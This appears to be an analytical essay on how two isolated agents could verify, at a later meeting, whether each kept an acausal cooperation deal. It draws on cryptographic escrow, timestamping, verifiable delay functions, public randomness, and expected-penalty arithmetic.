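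B may not want to show A everything at once, since a full list of its sites would also be a list of targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) addresses the same concern in talks about North Korea's nuclear weapons. It divides the country into 151,200 grid points and gives each one a sealed entry, even if nothing is there. The country hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on for 18 levels until one hash is left, called the root. North Korean diplomats could commit to the complete declaration by bringing this single number to the talks on a piece of paper. To open one entry, the country reveals that entry and 18 hashes, which disclose nothing about any other site.

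This would work for B even if nobody had seen the root before the meeting. B hands over the root before A names the entries it wants to see, so B can no longer adjust them to suit A's choice.

However, the root does not show that the entries are true. Philippe and colleagues rely on inspectors to check each site the country reveals. If the other side suspects an undeclared site, it names the coordinates and the country opens the entry for them. If the entry records nothing there, inspectors go and look.

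Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a log for each warhead, with zero-knowledge proofs that every update obeys the treaty. They accept that any such system "ultimately relies on accurate underlying data". They expect the data to be accurate because a country that kept false records could lose track of its own warheads, and foreign satellites might expose the discrepancy. B has less reason to keep an accurate log, since it may need the log only for the meeting.

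The record also doesn't prove that it is complete. B could keep two logs, one in which it cooperates and one in which it defects, and open whichever suits it. Haber and Stornetta (1991) point out in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* that a company can make its documents more credible by routinely time-stamping all of them. By the time anyone knows which documents are incriminating, it is too late to alter them, and a daily log reveals whether any have disappeared. But B knows from the start which entries would incriminate it, so it can falsify them as it writes them.

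### Dating the record

Suppose B defects for 999 years and then, in the last year before the meeting, writes a log that records a thousand years of cooperation. All the hashes and signatures would be valid. To detect the forgery, A would need to know when B wrote the log.

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, explain how to limit a record's age in both directions. A record is no older than an event it reports if nobody could have predicted that event, so a document that quotes today's lottery numbers can't have been written yesterday. A record is no younger than an event it caused if others observed that event, so a document whose hash appears in today's newspaper must have existed before the newspaper was printed. The company Surety has dated documents in this second way since 1995. It prints its current hash in the New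 York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020).

A and B can set a maximum age for an entry in B's log without any contact, because both can watch the sky. *Unlocking the hidden potential of pulsar astronomy* (2025) discusses pulsars, spinning stars that emit radio pulses, as a public source of random numbers. Anyone with a large telescope can observe them, and they are hard to jam or imitate. However, neighbouring pulses can resemble each other, which leaves less randomness to extract. Pulsar beams are also narrow, so agents in very different directions might not see the same pulses. They could instead use an exploding star, whose light spreads in all directions. If the entry contains detailed measurements of the explosion that match A's, B wrote it after the light reached B.

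An artificial source needs more trust. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) warns that a compromised randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at regular intervals, might draw its numbers in advance. If B saw them early, it could make its record before they were published. *Certified Randomness with Optimal Rate* (2026) proposes a beacon that can run on a single untrusted quantum device and ties each new number to all the earlier ones. A and B would both still have to receive the beacon's numbers.

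To catch a last-minute forgery by B, A must establish a minimum age for the entry, and isolation is a much greater obstacle to this. *Non-Interactive Timestamping in the Bounded Storage Model* (Moran, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2008) explains why. Suppose that an honest B writes an entry in year 1 and sends nothing until year 1,000. A dishonest B can wait until year 1,000, carry out the same steps, and get the same result. Secret keys do not help, because the forger is B and has all of B's keys. Messages from A to B do not help either, because B can store them until it needs them. Only a message from B, to A or to a witness that A can later consult, rules out the forgery.

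A long chain of time-stamps can't replace an independent witness. Haber and Stornetta link each client's stamp to those of other clients, so that a suspicious challenger can contact the others and compare. A forger can still cheat by making a fake chain long enough to exhaust the challenger. If B has been alone for a thousand years, it could have invented every other client in its chain. Buldas, Laud and colleagues add in *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes* that hashes establish only relative order. To date someone else's stamp, a verifier has to compare it with stamps on random numbers she submitted herself. A can't submit anything to B's chain before they meet.

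### Two ways around the missing witness

B can show that an entry has a minimum age by feeding it into a verifiable delay function, a calculation that takes a long time to run but that anyone can check quickly. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors do not speed it up. If B keeps the function running until the meeting, the number of steps shows roughly how long ago B wrote the entry.

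Landerreche, Stevens and Schaffner prove in *Non-interactive Cryptographic Timestamping based on Verifiable Delay Functions* that a forger whose hardware is k times as fast as an honest user's can make a record look at most k times its true age. If B shows a thousand years' worth of steps, and its hardware is at most twice as fast as A assumes, the entry is at least 500 years old. Landerreche and colleagues assume that k is no more than 2, but say they can't guarantee this. A would know even less about the hardware of an agent it had never met. The method also doesn't stop B from making an old record look younger, or from running a second calculation for a second log.

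Moran and colleagues offer another method that relies on limited memory. Suppose A and B both receive a random broadcast of a trillion bits, too long for either to store in full. B's document determines 10 million positions in the broadcast, and B stores the bits at those positions. A stores the bits at 10 million positions of its own, chosen at random. When B later presents the document and its bits, A can check the bits at about 100 positions that it also stored. If B had kept half of the broadcast and written the document afterwards, it would have to guess about 50 of those 100 bits, and its chance of getting them all right would be less than one in a million billion.

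But a B that can store half the broadcast can honestly stamp 50,000 documents while it is being sent, so it could easily stamp one log containing "cooperated" and another containing "defected". Moran and colleagues suggest using the method to show that someone knew an unpredictable fact at a certain time. That works when there are too many possibilities for B to stamp them all, but the method is of little use when there are only two.

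A delivered hash has a similar weakness. B could mislead A by sending a public witness the hashes of both logs, unless the witness kept a list of everything B had sent.

### When an expected meeting sustains cooperation

The record can sustain cooperation only if B worries in advance about what A will do at the meeting. Let *q* be the probability that they meet, *d* the probability that A then detects a breach, and *L* the loss that A imposes on B if it does. If A cooperates, B gains 2 by defecting, because it gets 5 instead of 3. B therefore does better by cooperating only if

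*q* · *d* · *L* > 2.

If the chance of meeting, *q*, is 10 per cent, *L* has to exceed about 22 with a good record (*d* = 0.9) and 100 with a poor one (*d* = 0.2). A better record can make cooperation worthwhile when the available penalty is moderate. If *L* is 50, the expected loss is 4.5 with the good record and 1 with the poor one. Cryptography raises *d*, but if *q* is zero, no record is good enough, because B's incentive comes from the contact it expects.

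The sealed declaration might raise *d* because it lists the sites, so A can choose among them at random and B has to reveal only the ones A picks. Without it, a cautious B might offer to show only a few sites, and a dishonest B would pick finished ones. Suppose B promised to build something at 1,000 sites but skipped 100 of them. If A visits 2 sites at random, it has about a 19 per cent chance of finding a skipped one. If it visits 22, the chance is about 90 per cent.

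False alarms weaken B's incentive to cooperate, because B may suffer the loss anyway. If A wrongly accuses a cooperative B with probability *e*, the condition becomes *q* · (*d* − *e*) · *L* > 2. With *d* at 0.2, a 5 per cent chance of a false accusation raises the necessary loss from 100 to about 133.

B must also believe that A will impose the loss. By the time they meet, B's breach is in the past, and A gains nothing from punishing it unless A expects to deal with B again. The most believable penalty is probably to refuse future cooperation. If the two would otherwise play many more rounds with the same payoffs, B would lose 2 each time A refused, the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. B would lose more than 22 after 12 rounds and more than 100 after 51. But A would lose just as much in each round, so B might hope to persuade A to resume cooperating.

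### Promises that others can check afterwards

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study ex post verifiable commitments, which are promises about a game that others can check by watching how it is played. They argue that a court or a loss of reputation can enforce such promises, and that any outside enforcement probably requires them.

One of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples is a dispute between two countries over a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can send its navy or announce a claim, and if both send their navies there is a war. Instead, the countries agree in advance on a better way of settling the dispute for each pair of choices. Each then writes its choice on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. Some of the settlements are lotteries, such as one that gives one country a two-thirds chance of getting its way and the other a one-third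 chance. Nobody can tell from the outcome alone whether a country used the right odds, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest using a cryptographic coin flip or public randomness.

A and B could use an event in the sky as public randomness and check each other's lotteries when they meet. But the countries agree on their promises before they play, whereas A and B would each have to guess what terms the other had in mind. If B had faithfully kept to different terms, even a perfect record would not help.

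The usual promise in an acausal deal is also only partly verifiable in this sense, because it is conditional. If B promised to cooperate if and only if A did, and both cooperated, A can confirm at the meeting that B cooperated, but not what B would have done if A had defected. B could open a program containing its full policy, but A would still need evidence that this program had controlled B's move a thousand years earlier.

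### Cubes for aliens

*Acausal Now*, a speculative LessWrong post by Christopher King, applies the same idea to aliens that humanity might meet one day. His mechanism uses impact certificates, which are tradable claims to the credit for a good deed. If people expect some aliens to like giant cubes, they can build cubes now and sell certificates for them to investors, who hope the aliens will one day buy the certificates. Anyone who thinks cubes are a bad bet can wager against them, and the builders can use such wagers as insurance.

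Ordinary causation is enough to explain this bargain, which King calls retrocausal. The cubes come first, and the aliens then see them and pay. In this case *d* hardly needs cryptography, since a giant cube is hard to fake or overlook, though a tamper-evident log could show who owned each certificate and prevent double sales.

The price is a bigger problem. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of meeting aliens, a 20 per cent chance that they like cubes and a 50 per cent chance that they are willing to pay. The chance of a sale is then 1 per cent, so the aliens would have to pay 100 times what the cubes cost for the sellers to break even on average. If investors also wanted interest of 1 per cent a year for a thousand years, that price would have to be multiplied by about another 21,000. *L* is discounted in the same way if B cares less about distant losses than present ones.

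King acknowledges that the aliens may find the certificates silly and refuse to buy. They already have the cubes, just as A already has the benefit of B's cooperation. He replies that if humanity meets many civilisations, only one has to buy, and that some deeds, such as work on AI safety, might appeal to many.

The post then discusses bargains with fictional aliens, which a commenter calls "mostly wishful thinking" because an author can cancel the deal at any time and the characters, who are only as clever as the author makes them, can't stop this. This objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the proposal about real aliens. King replies that the enforcement mechanism is "staying true to your promise", or rather the agents' ability to predict each other's honesty. A and B would also be relying on this ability.

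### Messages that get no reply

Sometimes the channel runs in only one direction, as when B broadcasts towards A's part of the galaxy or leaves a vault for whoever comes later. Such a message can contain a non-interactive proof and an attestation about B's hardware. A can't send B a random number to include as evidence that the attestation is fresh, but B can include measurements of a recent stellar explosion instead. A then knows that the hardware signed the attestation after the explosion, but not what it has been running since. If the broadcast comes from a thousand light years away, the attestation is at least a thousand years old when it arrives.

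Broadcasting also lets A witness the order in which B sends things. A can receive a sealed value this year and its key next century, and B needs no reply. A vault is less useful because a visitor who finds the sealed value and the key together can't tell which came first.

B can't confirm that A exists, has received the message or has understood it. Suppose that A defects if it hears nothing, but that B's message, if it arrives, convinces A that B's machinery will cooperate whatever A does. Let *r* be the probability that the message arrives and A responds by cooperating. B's expected payoff is 3*r* if it cooperates and sends the message, and 1 if it defects and stays silent, so cooperating is better only if *r* is above 1/3. If only half of such messages arrive, A must be more than two-thirds likely to reciprocate when one does.

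B's reasoning here is causal, because its message may change what A does. But once A has proof that B will cooperate unconditionally, causal decision theory recommends that A defect. B should therefore send the message only if it predicts that A reasons differently, and it can't check this prediction.

If the channel runs only from A to B, B could read A's program and cooperate because of it, but A would have to predict that B had received the program and responded by cooperating.

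A may also be unable to impose the penalty *L*. If B leaves behind a vault and then ceases to exist, A can't punish it for lying. B would have a motive to be honest only if it cared about something A could still affect, such as B's successors.

### What A still has to predict

Even with a two-way meeting ahead, A and B have to choose before it happens. Suppose that the expected loss *q* · *d* · *L* is 3, and that an agent punishes a breach only if it kept its own side of the deal. The Prisoner's Dilemma then becomes a different game:

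| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to cooperate, A should cooperate too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. If A expects B to defect, A should defect, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria, and the expected meeting doesn't determine which one the agents reach.

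A does better by cooperating if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate. In general, if A's probability that B cooperates is *x*, the expected loss has to exceed 1 + 1/*x* for A to do better by cooperating. This threshold is 2 when A is certain that B will cooperate, 6 when *x* is 0.2, and 11 when *x* is 0.1. With a 10 per cent chance of meeting and a 90 per cent chance of detection, the loss itself would have to exceed 122 when *x* is 0.1.

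A's estimate of *x* depends on whether B expects a meeting, has thought of the same deal, and believes A will look at the record and act on it. Until the agents meet, A can judge these only from their common past and from general reasoning about what agents like B tend to do.
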